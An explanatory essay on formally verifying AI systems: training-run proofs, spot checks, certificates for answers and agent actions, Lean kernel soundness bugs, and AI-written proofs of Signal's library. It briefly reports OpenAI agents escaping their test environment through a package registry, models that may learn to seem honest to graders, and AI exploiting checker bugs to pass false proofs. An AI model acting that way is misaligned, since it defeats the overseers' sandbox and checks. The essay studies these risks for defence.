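The agents trained on CoinRun learned to run to the end of the level because the coin was always at the end. A proof of that training run would have confirmed every level, reward and update, all of which fitted "get the coin" and "go to the end" equally well. Similarly, a model trained on a constitution might learn to be honest, or to seem honest to whoever grades its answers. Both behaviours earn the same score wherever the graders judge correctly. Finding out which the model learned requires examining cases where the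 two differ, or understanding the weights.

Experience with earlier models could make claims about a training run more informative. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests that researchers may eventually find that certain architectures and training methods are much less risky, and that flexHEG chips could then verify that a developer had used them. The inference from the method to the model's behaviour would be statistical. If 300 models trained in the same way were all safe, we could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such models are unsafe. But developers don't train 300 frontier models in the same way, and a model ten times larger than earlier ones may not behave like them.

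## When do local checks add up to a general guarantee?

Nobody can examine a large model or a long training run all at once, so most of the checks described so far are local. Each covers one training step, the region around one image, one component or one reply. A claim about the whole needs an argument that connects these checks, and for some kinds of harm there isn't one.

### Steps and invariants

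A fact about a process is an inductive invariant if it holds at the start and no step can make it false. It then holds after any number of steps, even if nobody inspects them.

The valve network can serve as an example again. Its output stays between 0 and 1 for every input exactly when

$$b=-a\quad\text{and}\quad 0\le a\le 1$$

The original weights $(1,-1)$ meet this condition, but one ordinary training step broke it. Suppose the developer adds a correction after each update that replaces $a$ with $(a-b)/2$, clips the result to between 0 and 1, and then sets $b$ to $-a$. The corrected weights meet the condition whatever the update was, so the condition is an invariant for any training data and any number of steps. The network can still learn. The step that led to $(0.8,-1.1)$ now ends at $(0.95,-0.95)$, which moves the output for input 2 from 1 to 0.95, towards the target of 0.5. Each repetition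 removes 10% of the remaining error.

An invariant often has to include more than the property people care about. For the vancomycin controller, the proof needed both the fact that the concentration is below the limit now and the fact that every earlier dose has already peaked. Otherwise, a dose the patient took an hour ago might still be raising the concentration.

The same reasoning lets a checker confirm a long calculation piece by piece. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) uses a table of powers in which each column contains a claim, such as $2^2=4$, and a pointer to the column it relies on, here $2^1=2$. The checker checks each column separately. A column passes if its exponent is 0 and its result is 1, or if its result is the base times the result in the column it points to, where the exponent is one lower. If every column passes, every claim in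 the table is true. A table that contains only $2^2=4$ fails, even though the claim is correct, because the column it relies on is missing.

Finding an invariant that would make a language model's training run safe is much harder. A limit on the size of the weights is easy to maintain, but a harmful model can have small weights. Differential privacy does better, because privacy losses add up in a known way. If each step has an $\epsilon$ of 0.0001 (with $\delta=0$), then after $t$ steps the total is at most $0.0001t$, or 1 after 10,000 steps. But this bound limits only the influence of single examples.

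At the start of training, the weights are random and the model produces gibberish, so it doesn't yet satisfy "the model refuses to help with weapons." It does satisfy "the model gives no useful help with weapons," but only because it can't do anything yet. To be an invariant, this property would have to stay true while the model learns chemistry. No update rule that lets a model learn from arbitrary data can guarantee that, since some data would teach it to help. A developer could try to prove the property for the batches it actually used, but would then need a new proof about the entire network after every update, and nobody can yet produce such a proof.

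### Spot checks

Auditors who can't check every step can check some of them, as in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). If a developer altered a share $p$ of the steps, and an auditor checks $k$ steps at random, the probability of finding at least one altered step is about

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If the developer altered 1% of a million steps, an auditor who checks 500 at random has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one altered step. But if the developer altered a single step, an auditor who checks 1,000 has only a 0.1% chance of finding it, and would have to check 950,000 to reach 95%.

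A dishonest developer can cheat by faking a single step. It could train a different model elsewhere and substitute that model's weights at step 600,000. Every later step would pass its check because it would be computed correctly from the substituted weights.

Sampling works better for claims about averages. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how an auditor can confirm such a claim with much less work if the model's owner helps, even if the auditor doesn't trust the owner. Suppose a company claims that its model gives useful answers to 90% of medical questions, and the auditor wants to know if the true figure is 89% or less. Working alone, the auditor would have to score roughly 10,000 answers. In the simplest protocol, the auditor draws 10,000 questions and the company scores all the answers. If only 89% of them are useful but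 the company reports 90%, at least 100 of its scores, or 1%, must be false, so the auditor will very probably find a false one by rescoring 500 at random.

The auditor still needs all 10,000 questions, and Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol can avoid this in general when the questions come from real use. They assume that the auditor collects the questions after training ends, so the company can't tune the model to them.

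Human judgment makes the test less precise. If the company's raters and the auditor's disagree about some answers, an honest company will sometimes seem to have lied. Couteau and colleagues offer a protocol that allows for this, but it can only settle differences of more than twice the average disagreement. If the two sets of raters disagree on 3% of answers, the difference must be more than 6 percentage points. Even a perfect estimate of the average would not show whether the worst answers all go to patients with the same rare disease.

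### Making one error visible everywhere

A random sample usually misses a single altered step because the alteration changes only one entry in the log. A probabilistically checkable proof solves this by rewriting the log so that one error changes nearly all of it.

Suppose the log consists of two numbers, 3 and 5. They determine a straight line, which continues 7, 9, 11 and so on, and the prover publishes its first hundred values. If someone changes the 5 to a 6, the line becomes 3, 6, 9, 12, and 99 of the 100 values are different. A log with a million entries determines a polynomial curve in the same way, and two different such curves agree at fewer than a million points. So if the prover publishes 100 million values, changing one entry in the log changes more than 99% of them.

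The rule that connects each step to the next becomes an equation between such polynomials. If the computation breaks the rule even once, the equation fails at almost every point, so the checker can catch the error by checking a few random points. The checker must also test that almost all the published values lie on one curve, since a cheating prover could publish any values. According to the PCP theorem of 1992, a prover can write any mathematical proof in a form that lets the checker read only a fixed number of bits, however long the proof is.

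If a false proof has at most a one-half chance of passing one round of checks, it has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing twenty independent rounds. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes how repeated challenges like these could convince experts that someone has proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem, without revealing the proof.

*On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) explains a related method, in which the checker questions two provers separately and compares their answers. *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* describes a version by Silvio Micali that needs only one prover and no back-and-forth. The checker's time grows with a power of the logarithm of the number of steps, and going from a million steps to a trillion only doubles that logarithm.

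These proofs overcome the weakness of spot checks, but only for claims about computation. Micali's version shows that a given machine accepts a given input within a given number of steps. Applied to training, it would prove a claim about the training run, but it wouldn't show how the model behaves.

### Covering all the inputs

To prove something about every input, a verifier can divide the space of inputs into boxes and prove it for each box. The results add up to a proof for the whole space if the boxes leave no gaps.

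The aircraft networks have five inputs, so it takes $10^5=100{,}000$ boxes to cover every input if each box spans a tenth of each input's range. At two seconds per box, the proofs would take a little over two days. A small image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs and needs $10^{784}$ boxes. Language models are no easier, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows $50{,}000^{100}\approx10^{470}$ possible prompts of 100 tokens.

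Proofs of local robustness usually cover small boxes around test images. If a verifier proved 10,000 such images robust to changes of up to 8 levels out of 255 in every pixel, the boxes would fill less than one part in $10^{900}$ of the space of possible images. The proofs imply nothing about images outside the boxes. If the test images are a random sample, the share certified robust estimates the share for new images from the same source, but not for images from elsewhere.

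A proof about realistic images could be enough if every input came from a camera, because most possible images are random noise that no camera would produce. However, nobody has a formula for which images are realistic, and an attacker can submit images that no camera took.

Some proofs use a property of the whole network instead of checking each box. If the output never falls when any input rises, it is highest when every input is at its maximum, so one evaluation replaces all $10^{784}$ boxes. A developer can guarantee this property by building a ReLU network with no negative weights. That could suit some credit scores, but not handwritten digit recognition, where extra ink can be evidence against a digit.

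### Joining components

Guarantees for separate components combine when each one establishes what the next one assumes. If the valve network's output is provably between 0 and 1, and a motor controller provably sets the valve correctly for any number in that range, the two proofs combine. If the controller instead treats its input as a percentage, both proofs may still be correct about their own components, but an output of 1, meant as fully open, opens the valve by 1%.

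If components pass on errors, the proof also has to track how the errors grow. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* does this for a chain of stages, such as one that turns a question into a vector, finds relevant documents and decides which claims to include in an answer. Each stage $i$ has a margin $m_i$, and any change to its input smaller than this leaves its decision the same. It also has a gain $g_i$, the most by which it can multiply such a change. The final decision then stays the same for any initial change smaller than

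$$B=\min_i \frac{m_i}{g_1g_2\cdots g_{i-1}}$$

For example, suppose three stages have margins of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and the first two have gains of 2 and 3. The limits are 0.5, $0.6/2=0.3$ and $0.9/6=0.15$, so the chain tolerates changes below 0.15. A stage that picks an item from a list has a gain of zero as long as it picks the same item, because every later stage then receives exactly the same input.

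Lean has checked this theorem for two stages, but the version for any number of stages has only a written proof so far. There is also a gap at the start of the chain, because users type text and the formula needs a distance between texts. The first stage's certificate covers a declared list of rewordings, so a user who words the question differently gets no guarantee unless the developer can also limit how far the new wording moves the vector.

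Local checks are harder to combine into a general guarantee for loops than for chains. If an agent's output becomes part of its next input and each round multiplies an error by up to 1.1, the error can grow 117-fold in 50 rounds. If the factor is 0.9, the error shrinks toward zero.

If two components each work 90% of the time, both work together between 80% and 90% of the time, depending on how often they fail on the same inputs. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* points out that no formula using only the separate success rates can give the exact figure. Adding up the failure rates always gives an upper limit on how often at least one component fails, so ten components that each fail at most 1% of the time all work at least 90% of the time. For a hundred such components, that limit is 100%, which guarantees nothing.

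*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) proposes attaching machine-readable safety claims to data, models and tools and combining them automatically as developers build a system. In one example, two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on each answer, and Zhao suggests the lower score as a conservative value for the pair. But the pair's score can be lower than 0.6 if the system needs both models to be right. An attack could defeat the first model on 20% of inputs and the second on a different 40%, leaving 40% on which both are right and a score of 0.4.

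A system can also be unsafe when every part meets its own guarantee. For example, an assistant might have one tool that reads private files but never sends anything over the internet, and another that sends messages but never opens private files. If the assistant copies a file's contents from the first tool to the second, the file leaks even though both guarantees still hold. Preventing this requires a guarantee about where information can flow, covering the assistant as well as the tools.

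Attackers look for combinations of flaws, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke out of their test environment. According to Kang and Kim, the agents left through the environment's package registry, which supplies software and was the only component with limited internet access. Testing each flaw separately might not have shown how far the agents could get by combining the flaws.

### Certificates for single answers and actions

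A developer can make a model prove each answer it gives, which avoids having to prove that the model is always right. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) call such a model self-proving in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*. The model gives an answer and then responds to queries from a verifier, a simple program written by people for one task. For every input, a wrong answer has at most a small probability $s$ of passing, even if the model has unlimited computing power and was designed with full knowledge of how the verifier works.

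The model only has to succeed on average. If the verifier accepts its answers on a share $\beta$ of inputs, at least a share $\beta-s$ of its answers are correct. A user with one important question can run the verifier on the answer they received, which is more useful to them than an average. If the verifier rejects the answer, they can ask again or use another model.

Amit and colleagues trained a transformer to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove its answer. There is a standard certificate for this task. For 252 and 198, the answer is 18, and the certificate is the pair 4 and $-5$. The checker confirms that 18 divides both numbers and that

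$$4\times252-5\times198=18$$

Since 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18, any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide 18, so it can't be larger than 18. Checking this takes a few multiplications, regardless of the transformer's size or the goal it has learned.

If every answer has to pass the verifier before anyone can use it, the guarantee extends to the whole system. But small errors add up. With an $s$ of one in a million, the chance that a wrong answer gets through in 1,000 attempts is at most 0.1%. The problem is more serious with human checkers, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that much of the research on checking outputs assumes these checkers make no mistakes. Someone who misses 5% of wrong answers has a 64% chance of accepting at least one of twenty wrong answers, if the mistakes are independent.

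Gabbay proposes similar certificates for an AI agent's actions, such as approving an invoice. The organisation writes its policy in logic, and a compiler translates it into an expression that equals zero when the action complies and is positive otherwise. "Equals" becomes a squared difference, "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. Suppose the amount $x$ must match the order $p$, and the approver $u$ must be employee 7 or employee 9. The expression is

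$$(x-p)^2+(u-7)^2(u-9)^2$$

For an invoice of 500 against an order of 500, approved by employee 7, the expression equals 0. If the invoice is for 510, the expression equals 100 and the system rejects it. The agent attaches a cryptographic proof that the expression is zero, and this proof can keep some of the data secret. Gabbay reports no measurements of speed or cost, and stresses that the proof doesn't show that the policy was the right one.

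Certificates for single actions can form a chain. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, each action has one condition that must hold before it and another that must hold after, and the state after one action must be the state before the next. If the conditions require the state to be safe, safety is an invariant of everything the agent does. This invariant is much easier to find than one for training because it concerns files or payments rather than weights.

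The paper tests such a gate in a small file system with nine commands. GPT-5, the model controlling the agent, ignored nearly all the instructions meant to trick it, so the experimenters inserted 18 unsafe commands directly. The gate blocked 12 of them and none of the six legitimate commands that deleted or changed files. A list of forbidden patterns blocked only five of the unsafe commands. Of the six unsafe commands that the gate allowed, one moved a recent file, because the rule for moving files didn't check their age. The other five were deletions, which the gate allowed because the agent's limit was five. It blocked the sixth deletion.

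### Harm that no single output contains

The policy allowed each of those five deletions, but the experimenters still counted them as unsafe. The same problem arises if a bank limits each transfer to \$1,000 and an agent makes a hundred transfers of \$999. The bank can fix this by adding a running total to the state and keeping it below a daily limit. That works because someone identified which quantity to add up and every transfer passes through the gate. A running total would not catch an attacker who spreads the transfers over a hundred accounts at different banks, or who asks each of several models for one harmless-looking piece of a dangerous program.

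Advice usually has no quantity to track and no quick check for a right answer. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) observes that self-proving models and similar systems rely on hand-designed verifiers. People can write a verifier for common divisors, but not for whether a patient should have an operation, because the result may take years to appear and the right answer depends on what the patient values.

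A checker can still confirm something narrower, that few claims in a piece of advice contradict the source documents. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* describes a gate that splits an answer into claims, compares each with the documents the system retrieved, and blocks the answer if too many are contradicted. In a test with questions from HotpotQA, a public question-answering benchmark, it caught every contradiction the experimenters had inserted and wrongly blocked 6.4% of the other answers. The certificate depends on another model's judgment of what counts as a contradiction. An answer can agree with every document and still be bad advice, for example if it leaves out the treatment that would suit the patient best.

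A chatbot can persuade people in a way that no single reply reveals. Suppose it discusses an election with a million people and tells each of them one true fact about a candidate. If it nearly always picks an unflattering fact about one candidate and a flattering one about the other, every reply would pass an accuracy check, but the chatbot might still change the election result. No certificate for a single reply could rule out this bias, though an auditor could discover it by comparing thousands of replies.

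## What must still be trusted after a proof has been checked?

When a checker accepts a certificate, people still rely on several things that the certificate doesn't prove. Kang and Kim list four conditions that must all hold before an accepted safety proof means that the deployed system is safe:

- The checker is sound, so it accepts only real proofs.
- The theory behind the proof is consistent, so it doesn't also prove the opposite.
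- The definitions say what people meant.
- The mathematical model matches the deployed system.

No proof can establish for itself all four of soundness, consistency, the right definitions and an accurate model. Soundness and consistency are mathematical questions, but someone has to compare the definitions with what people wanted and the model with the system they built.

### Bugs in Lean's kernel

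Everything follows from a contradiction, so anyone who gets a checker to accept a proof of "False" can prove any statement, including that a dangerous model is safe. In July and August 2026, people found at least five ways to make Lean accept such a proof, most of them with the help of AI.

Patrick Hulin, with help from OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, found the bug that Lean 4.32.1 fixed on 22 July. Lean (2026) plays down the danger in its release notes, because an attacker would have to run malicious code in the same process as the kernel, and anyone able to do that already had more direct ways to cheat. The bug did not affect people who used comparator, the tool Lean recommends for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

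Three days later, Ramana Kumar published what looked like a complete disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, reports that both Lean's kernel and Nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it. The kernel had skipped a check on certain nested data types. Nanoda did not have this bug, but according to Lean's notes for version 4.32.2, Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and an unrelated bug in Nanoda. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes the developers as saying that Kumar had AI assistance and that they pushed a fix one hour after receiving a bug report.

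Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more faults, found with the company's internal models. They are described in the release notes for Lean 4.34.0, dated 14 September. One concerned the kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal. This test sometimes misses an equality, so it could confirm that A equals B and that B equals C, but fail to confirm that A equals C. The kernel also grouped expressions it had confirmed to be equal, and once A, B and C were in the same group, it accepted that A equals C. The result therefore depended on which comparisons the kernel had made earlier. A specially written file could use this to create a definition whose two halves disagreed, and derive False from it.

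| Fixed in | Fault | Did another check stop the exploit? |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 | Malicious code in the same process could trick the kernel | Yes, comparator was unaffected |
| 4.32.2 | Missing check on nested data types | No, the exploit passed comparator, and an added trick fooled Nanoda |
| 4.33.1 and 4.34.0 | Equality answers depended on earlier questions | Yes, Nanoda rejected both known exploits |
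| 4.33.1 and 4.34.0 | Faulty test of whether an expression is a proposition | No, Nanoda accepted the false proof too |
| 4.33.1 and 4.34.0 | A 32-bit memory counter could overflow | Yes, checkers that don't run on Lean's own runtime were unaffected |

The August release also replaced an old version of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic with very large numbers. The Lean project warns that bugs in earlier versions of GMP could, in rare cases, produce incorrect results.

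The known exploits all used deliberately constructed input, so a mathematician checking her own work is unlikely to trigger these faults by accident. But under an admission rule, the checker receives files from applicants who may want to cheat. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, expects more such cases because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

### Better checkers

One remedy is to run several checkers that different people wrote in different languages. The Lean Kernel Arena, where Lean publishes test results for such programs, includes checkers written in Rust, Haskell, C# and TeX. If two checkers each accept one false proof in a thousand and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false proof only once in a million. This calculation doesn't hold against an attacker, as Kumar's proof showed, because the attacker can look for a bug in each checker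 and put both exploits in the same file. A second checker still makes the attack harder, because the attacker has to find two bugs instead of one.

Another remedy is to keep the checker small enough for people to read, like Necula and Lee's five-page checker for packet filters. Lean's kernel does much more, and several of the 2026 bugs were in features that make it faster or more convenient, such as the stored equalities and the nested data types. A simpler kernel would have fewer features that could contain bugs, but it would check large proofs more slowly.

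Developers can also prove that the checker is correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reimplements Lean's checker in Lean itself, partly so that people can prove things about it. *Lean4Lean* argues that testing is poorly suited to soundness bugs, because these tend to occur in cases the developer never thought of. But a proof about a checker's source code doesn't cover the software that runs it. A checker written in Lean normally shares Lean's runtime, so the memory fault might have affected it too. The proof must also be checked, which requires another checker, and it must be about the program people actually use. The Lean proofs for FlashProve cover its protocol but not its fast everyday checker.

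### Evidence from network verifiers

Network verifiers such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN are much larger than a proof assistant's kernel, and most of them calculate with rounded numbers. A reported violation is easy to confirm by running the network on the input that causes it. A report that no violation exists can't be checked this way, and some tools in the annual verifier competition have wrongly reported that there was none.

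Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2025), consider it close to infeasible to prove a mature verifier correct. They would rather have the verifier write down evidence for each answer, in a form that a simpler program can check. For linear constraints, a result known as Farkas' lemma supplies this evidence. Take two constraints that no number satisfies:

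$$x\le 1\qquad\text{and}\qquad x\ge 2$$

Write the second as $-x\le -2$ and add it to the first. The $x$ cancels, which leaves

$$0\le -1$$

This is false, so no $x$ can satisfy both constraints. The certificate is the pair of multipliers $(1,1)$, meaning "take each constraint once". In general, for constraints $Av\le b$, a Farkas certificate is a list of multipliers $y$ with

$$y\ge 0,\qquad y^{\top}A=0,\qquad y^{\top}b<0$$

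By the lemma, such a list exists whenever the constraints have no solution. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) gives a checker that tests these three conditions using exact fractions, and proves that the list needs at most n + 1 non-zero multipliers, where n is the number of variables.

To prove a property of a ReLU network, Marabou splits the problem into linear cases and records the splits as a tree. One example is the claim that the earlier network, $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(1-2x)$, never exceeds 0.3 for $x$ from 0.4 to 0.6. A violation would need $y\ge 0.3$. If $2x-1$ is negative or zero, then $y=1-2x$, so a violation requires $2x\le 0.7$. Adding twice the constraint $-x\le -0.4$ gives $0\le -0.1$, a contradiction. If $2x-1$ is positive, then $y=2x-1$, so a violation requires $-2x\le -1.3$. Adding twice the constraint $x\le 0.6$ gives $0\le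 -0.1$ again. The proof log contains the split and a list of multipliers for each case. Marabou's proof checker confirms that the split covers every case and that each list produces a contradiction.

An earlier checker for these logs was a C++ program that rounded its numbers and had no proof of correctness. Desmartin and colleagues wrote a new one in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover. The new checker uses exact arithmetic, and they proved in Imandra that if it accepts a log, the constraints have no solution.

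Desmartin and colleagues tested the new checker on 456 claims about two small networks, one with 137 ReLUs that predicts vehicle collisions and one with 32 that steers a robot. It accepted every log. Marabou took about 5.5 seconds on average to prove a claim, and the new checker took about 25 seconds to check the proof, more than four times as long. The C++ checker had taken at most 0.03 seconds on average. They suspect that exact arithmetic and simple data structures account for most of the difference.

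They evaluated only logs smaller than 5 MB. They also switched off some of the shortcuts Marabou uses to tighten bounds because they had not yet proved them sound, though they consider these shortcuts key to handling larger networks. The correctness proof starts from a set of constraints and doesn't show that those constraints describe the right network or the right property.

### Is the theory consistent?

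A checker can follow the rules perfectly and still accept a false statement if the rules allow a contradiction. In the early 1970s, Jean-Yves Girard showed that a type theory proposed by the logician Per Martin-Löf was inconsistent, because it had a type of all types. Lean's theory belongs to the same family but avoids that contradiction by arranging its types in levels. Nobody has found a contradiction in Lean's theory, and the 2026 bugs were errors in the program rather than in the theory.

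Kang and Kim show that a safety proof only requires its theory to be consistent. Suppose a theory proved that the valve network with weights $(0.8,-1.1)$ never has a negative output. At $x=5$ the output is $-0.4$. The theory can carry out the few steps of arithmetic needed to calculate this, so it would also prove that the output is negative. A theory can therefore prove a false safety claim only if it contradicts itself.

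Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. A stronger theory could prove it, but then someone would have to trust that theory. Consistency may be the least worrying of the four conditions in practice, since mathematicians have studied the standard theories for a long time and every proof in a theory depends on the same assumption.

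Axioms that a project adds are more of a risk. If a developer assumes as an axiom that a classifier is always right, and the project also contains one example that it gets wrong, then every statement can be proved. Lean can list the axioms that a proof uses, so a careful reader could notice this one. A kernel bug would not show up that way, since the demonstration on the Openwall mailing list proved that 0 equals 1 without using any axioms.

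### Do the definitions say what people meant?

Even if people agree on what safety requires, someone can write it down wrongly. Verifiers look for violations, so the user has to describe the bad outcome. For the valve, this is an output below 0 *or* above 1. If an engineer writes "and" instead, the verifier looks for a number that is both at most 0 and at least 1. Adding $y\le 0$ and $-y\le -1$ gives $0\le -1$, which is a valid Farkas certificate. This certificate would appear to prove any network safe, including the valve network after the training step that broke it.

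A good way to catch this kind of mistake is to run the same query on a network with a known fault and see whether the verifier finds the fault.

The vancomycin theorem contained an error of this type, because its formula for the total concentration left out drug already in the patient's blood. Mathematicians face the same problem. OpenAI's October catalogue includes a formal result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, but, as Kang and Kim note, it lists its own review status as unchecked. Lean can confirm that the statement in the file is a theorem, but people have to read the definitions to see whether it is the theorem number theorists mean.

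### Does the model match the deployed system?

OpenAI's test environment failed in July because people misunderstood one component. According to Kang and Kim, the tests treated the package registry as a channel for fetching software. The registry in use could also be made to send requests to other servers. A valid proof that nothing could escape the environment as its designers understood it would not have stopped the agents from getting out.

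For neural networks, a common mismatch is that the proof uses real numbers while the computer rounds them. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) cites Kai Jia and Martin Rinard, who in 2020 exploited rounding errors to refute robustness claims about verified networks. Desmartin and colleagues also cite Zombori and colleagues, who in 2021 fooled a verifier that was supposed to settle every question correctly.

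Suppose one neuron adds up four numbers on the computer from the earlier rounding example, which keeps three significant digits:

$$-4-1000+1000+4$$

The exact answer is 0, and the computer gets 0 if it first adds each number to its opposite. If it adds from left to right, it loses the $-4$ to rounding and gets 4. A dishonest developer could multiply this neuron's output by a huge weight, so that the network behaves well on one chip and badly on another. A verifier that works with real numbers would treat the neuron as always 0 and certify the network.

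A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that its bounds are certain to contain the exact answer. But in this example, a verifier that pairs the numbers gets a bound of exactly 0, while the deployed network outputs 4. According to George and colleagues, Szász and colleagues made the general point in 2025 that a verifier can be sound for the network as a real-valued function without being sound for the deployed floating-point network.

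For an honestly built network, a safety margin may be enough to cover rounding error. If the right answer leads by 2 points and rounding can change each score by at most 0.001, rounding can't change the answer. Someone still has to prove that the 0.001 limit holds for the chip and software in use, and worst-case error bounds grow quickly in deep networks.

### One definition for running and proving

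Like rounding, converting a network between formats can make the verified version differ from the one in use. Developers usually write a network in PyTorch, export it to a standard file format and give that file to a verifier. Each conversion can change details such as how the software pads an image or which earlier words a language model can use.

George and colleagues built TorchLean to remove these conversions. A developer defines the network once, in Lean, and TorchLean turns the definition into a graph of basic operations. The same graph can run on exact real numbers for proofs, on intervals for bound propagation, or on a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit floating-point numbers. For basic arithmetic, George and colleagues prove that the bit-by-bit model returns the exact result correctly rounded, as long as the numbers don't overflow. The shape of each table of numbers is part of its type,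 so Lean rejects many programs that combine tables in the wrong way.

This precision makes computation much slower. In one experiment on a neural controller, a search step that took about 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python took about 1,212 seconds with the bit-by-bit model, roughly 80,000 times as long. On 30 questions about networks that read handwritten digits, TorchLean's own bound propagation proved 6. The outside tool α-CROWN reported 13 as safe, but George and colleagues accept such results only after Lean has replayed the bounds. Even that replay used the computer's fast floating-point numbers, which Lean's kernel cannot reason about.

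TorchLean can also run networks on graphics processors, the hardware that large models run on, but the proof doesn't yet cover the code that does so. George and colleagues state what the processor should compute for each operation, and then test or assume that it does. TorchLean makes it much clearer where the proof stops, but it covers far fewer operations than PyTorch.

### Everything behind one certificate

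Suppose the vancomycin team asked Marabou for a proof log and checked it with the Imandra program, instead of assuming that Marabou was right. The conclusion that a patient's concentration stays below the limit would still depend on all of the following:

| What has to be right | Condition | How people could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Imandra and the computer run the log checker correctly | Checker | Run a second checker on a different machine |
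| Rocq's kernel accepts only valid steps in the proof about repeated doses | Checker | Recheck the proof with an independent program |
| The theories behind Imandra and Rocq are consistent | Theory | Rely on long study, since neither theory can prove this about itself |
| The constraints describe this network, and the query describes an overdose | Definitions | Run the query on a network with a known fault |
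| Marabou's result is the statement that the Rocq proof assumes | Definitions | Compare the two, or prove the translation correct |
| The limit is medically safe, and the formula counts all the drug in the blood | Definitions | Have doctors and pharmacologists read them |
| The hospital runs the verified weights, and rounding can't push a dose over the limit | Model | Compare fingerprints and prove a bound on rounding error |
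| The patient absorbs and clears the drug as the equation predicts, and the patient receives exactly the doses the network chose | Model | Take blood tests and check the treatment record |

Every certificate that uses the same software shares the first three rows, so many people have a reason to look for errors there. The hospital has to check the last row again for each patient.

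## How much do AI-written proofs change?

A proof can be checked without knowing who wrote it, so a hospital could accept one from an AI system it doesn't trust. Tegmark and Omohundro based their 2023 case for provably safe AI on this fact. They argued that an AI cannot prove a false theorem, however clever it becomes. People therefore only need to understand the specification and the checker, and can leave the proof to the AI.

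They divided the work into discovering the necessary knowledge, writing a specification, writing code, and proving that the code meets the specification. They wanted people to stay in charge of the specification, with help from AI, and called writing the code and finding the proof "the two really hard steps". Their plan works only if all of the following are true:

- Checking a proof is cheap and reliable, even if a hostile AI wrote it.
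- AI can write the code and find the proofs.
- People can specify everything they need.
- AI can turn what neural networks have learned into ordinary code, which is easier to prove things about.
- Governments and companies agree that powerful hardware should run only code that comes with a proof.

The claim about checking has held up fairly well. The bugs in Lean's kernel let people prove false statements, but the developers could fix the bugs without reading any very long proofs.

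### Signal's encryption library

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) provides the best evidence that AI can find the proofs. It describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol that encrypts Signal messages.

The proofs cover the handshake, in which two phones agree on a secret key, and the "ratchet", which keeps changing that key. In simplified form, the ratchet computes

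$$k_{i+1}=H(k_i,s_i)$$

Here $k_i$ is the current key, $s_i$ is a fresh secret the two phones agree on, and $H$ is a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. A thief who steals $k_i$ can't work back to earlier keys, so old messages stay secret (forward secrecy). The thief also can't compute the next key without $s_i$, so later messages become secret again once the thief loses access to the phone (post-compromise security). Chaudhuri and colleagues also specified that the handshake keeps its key secret and that each person is really talking to the other.

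People and AI models wrote the specifications together, and human experts reviewed every one, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). Other agents then searched for proofs, which counted only if Lean's kernel accepted them against the approved specifications. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that the agents wrote just over 1.2 million lines of Lean about the protocol's mathematics and 5.3 million about the compiled program. Because the proofs about the compiled program concern its processor instructions, nobody has to trust the compiler that produced those instructions.

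The project took four weeks. The agents flagged 1% of the codebase for people to review. People also have to trust the roughly 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that the proofs depend on. At 1,000 lines a day, one person could read those lines in 26 days, but would need almost 18 years to read the proofs.

The researchers also put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code. In both cases, the system proved that the altered version was insecure. This is good evidence that the specifications weren't so weak that any program would satisfy them.

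The result doesn't cover the whole Signal app. Libnanews' *Signal* notes that it applies to a version for Linux on 64-bit Arm processors, and that the proofs assume the low-level cryptographic functions are correct. Tom's Hardware points out that an attacker could add message-copying code to the app, and that this sort of proof probably wouldn't catch it.

### Comparison with seL4 and CompCert

Before AI could do this work, the best-known verified programs included seL4, a small operating-system kernel, and CompCert, a C compiler. Tom's Hardware gives twenty years for the seL4 proof and six for CompCert. These are probably person-years, so comparing them directly with AlphaProof Code's four weeks is misleading. Nine people wrote the AlphaProof Code paper. If all of them worked full time for four weeks, they spent about 0.7 person-years, still far less than six or twenty.

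But the DeepMind team had some advantages over the seL4 and CompCert teams, which had to develop many of their methods as they went. According to Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026), the Signal Foundation had already verified smaller parts of the code. That work is part of Signal Shot, which the Beneficial AI Foundation, Signal and the Lean organisation launched in April 2026. Google declined to say what the analysis cost, so we can't compare the agents' computing bill with twenty years of salaries.

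*CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how AI agents moved the CompCert compiler to Lean in six weeks. The agents had an existing proof to follow, so this is better evidence that AI can translate proofs than that it can discover them.

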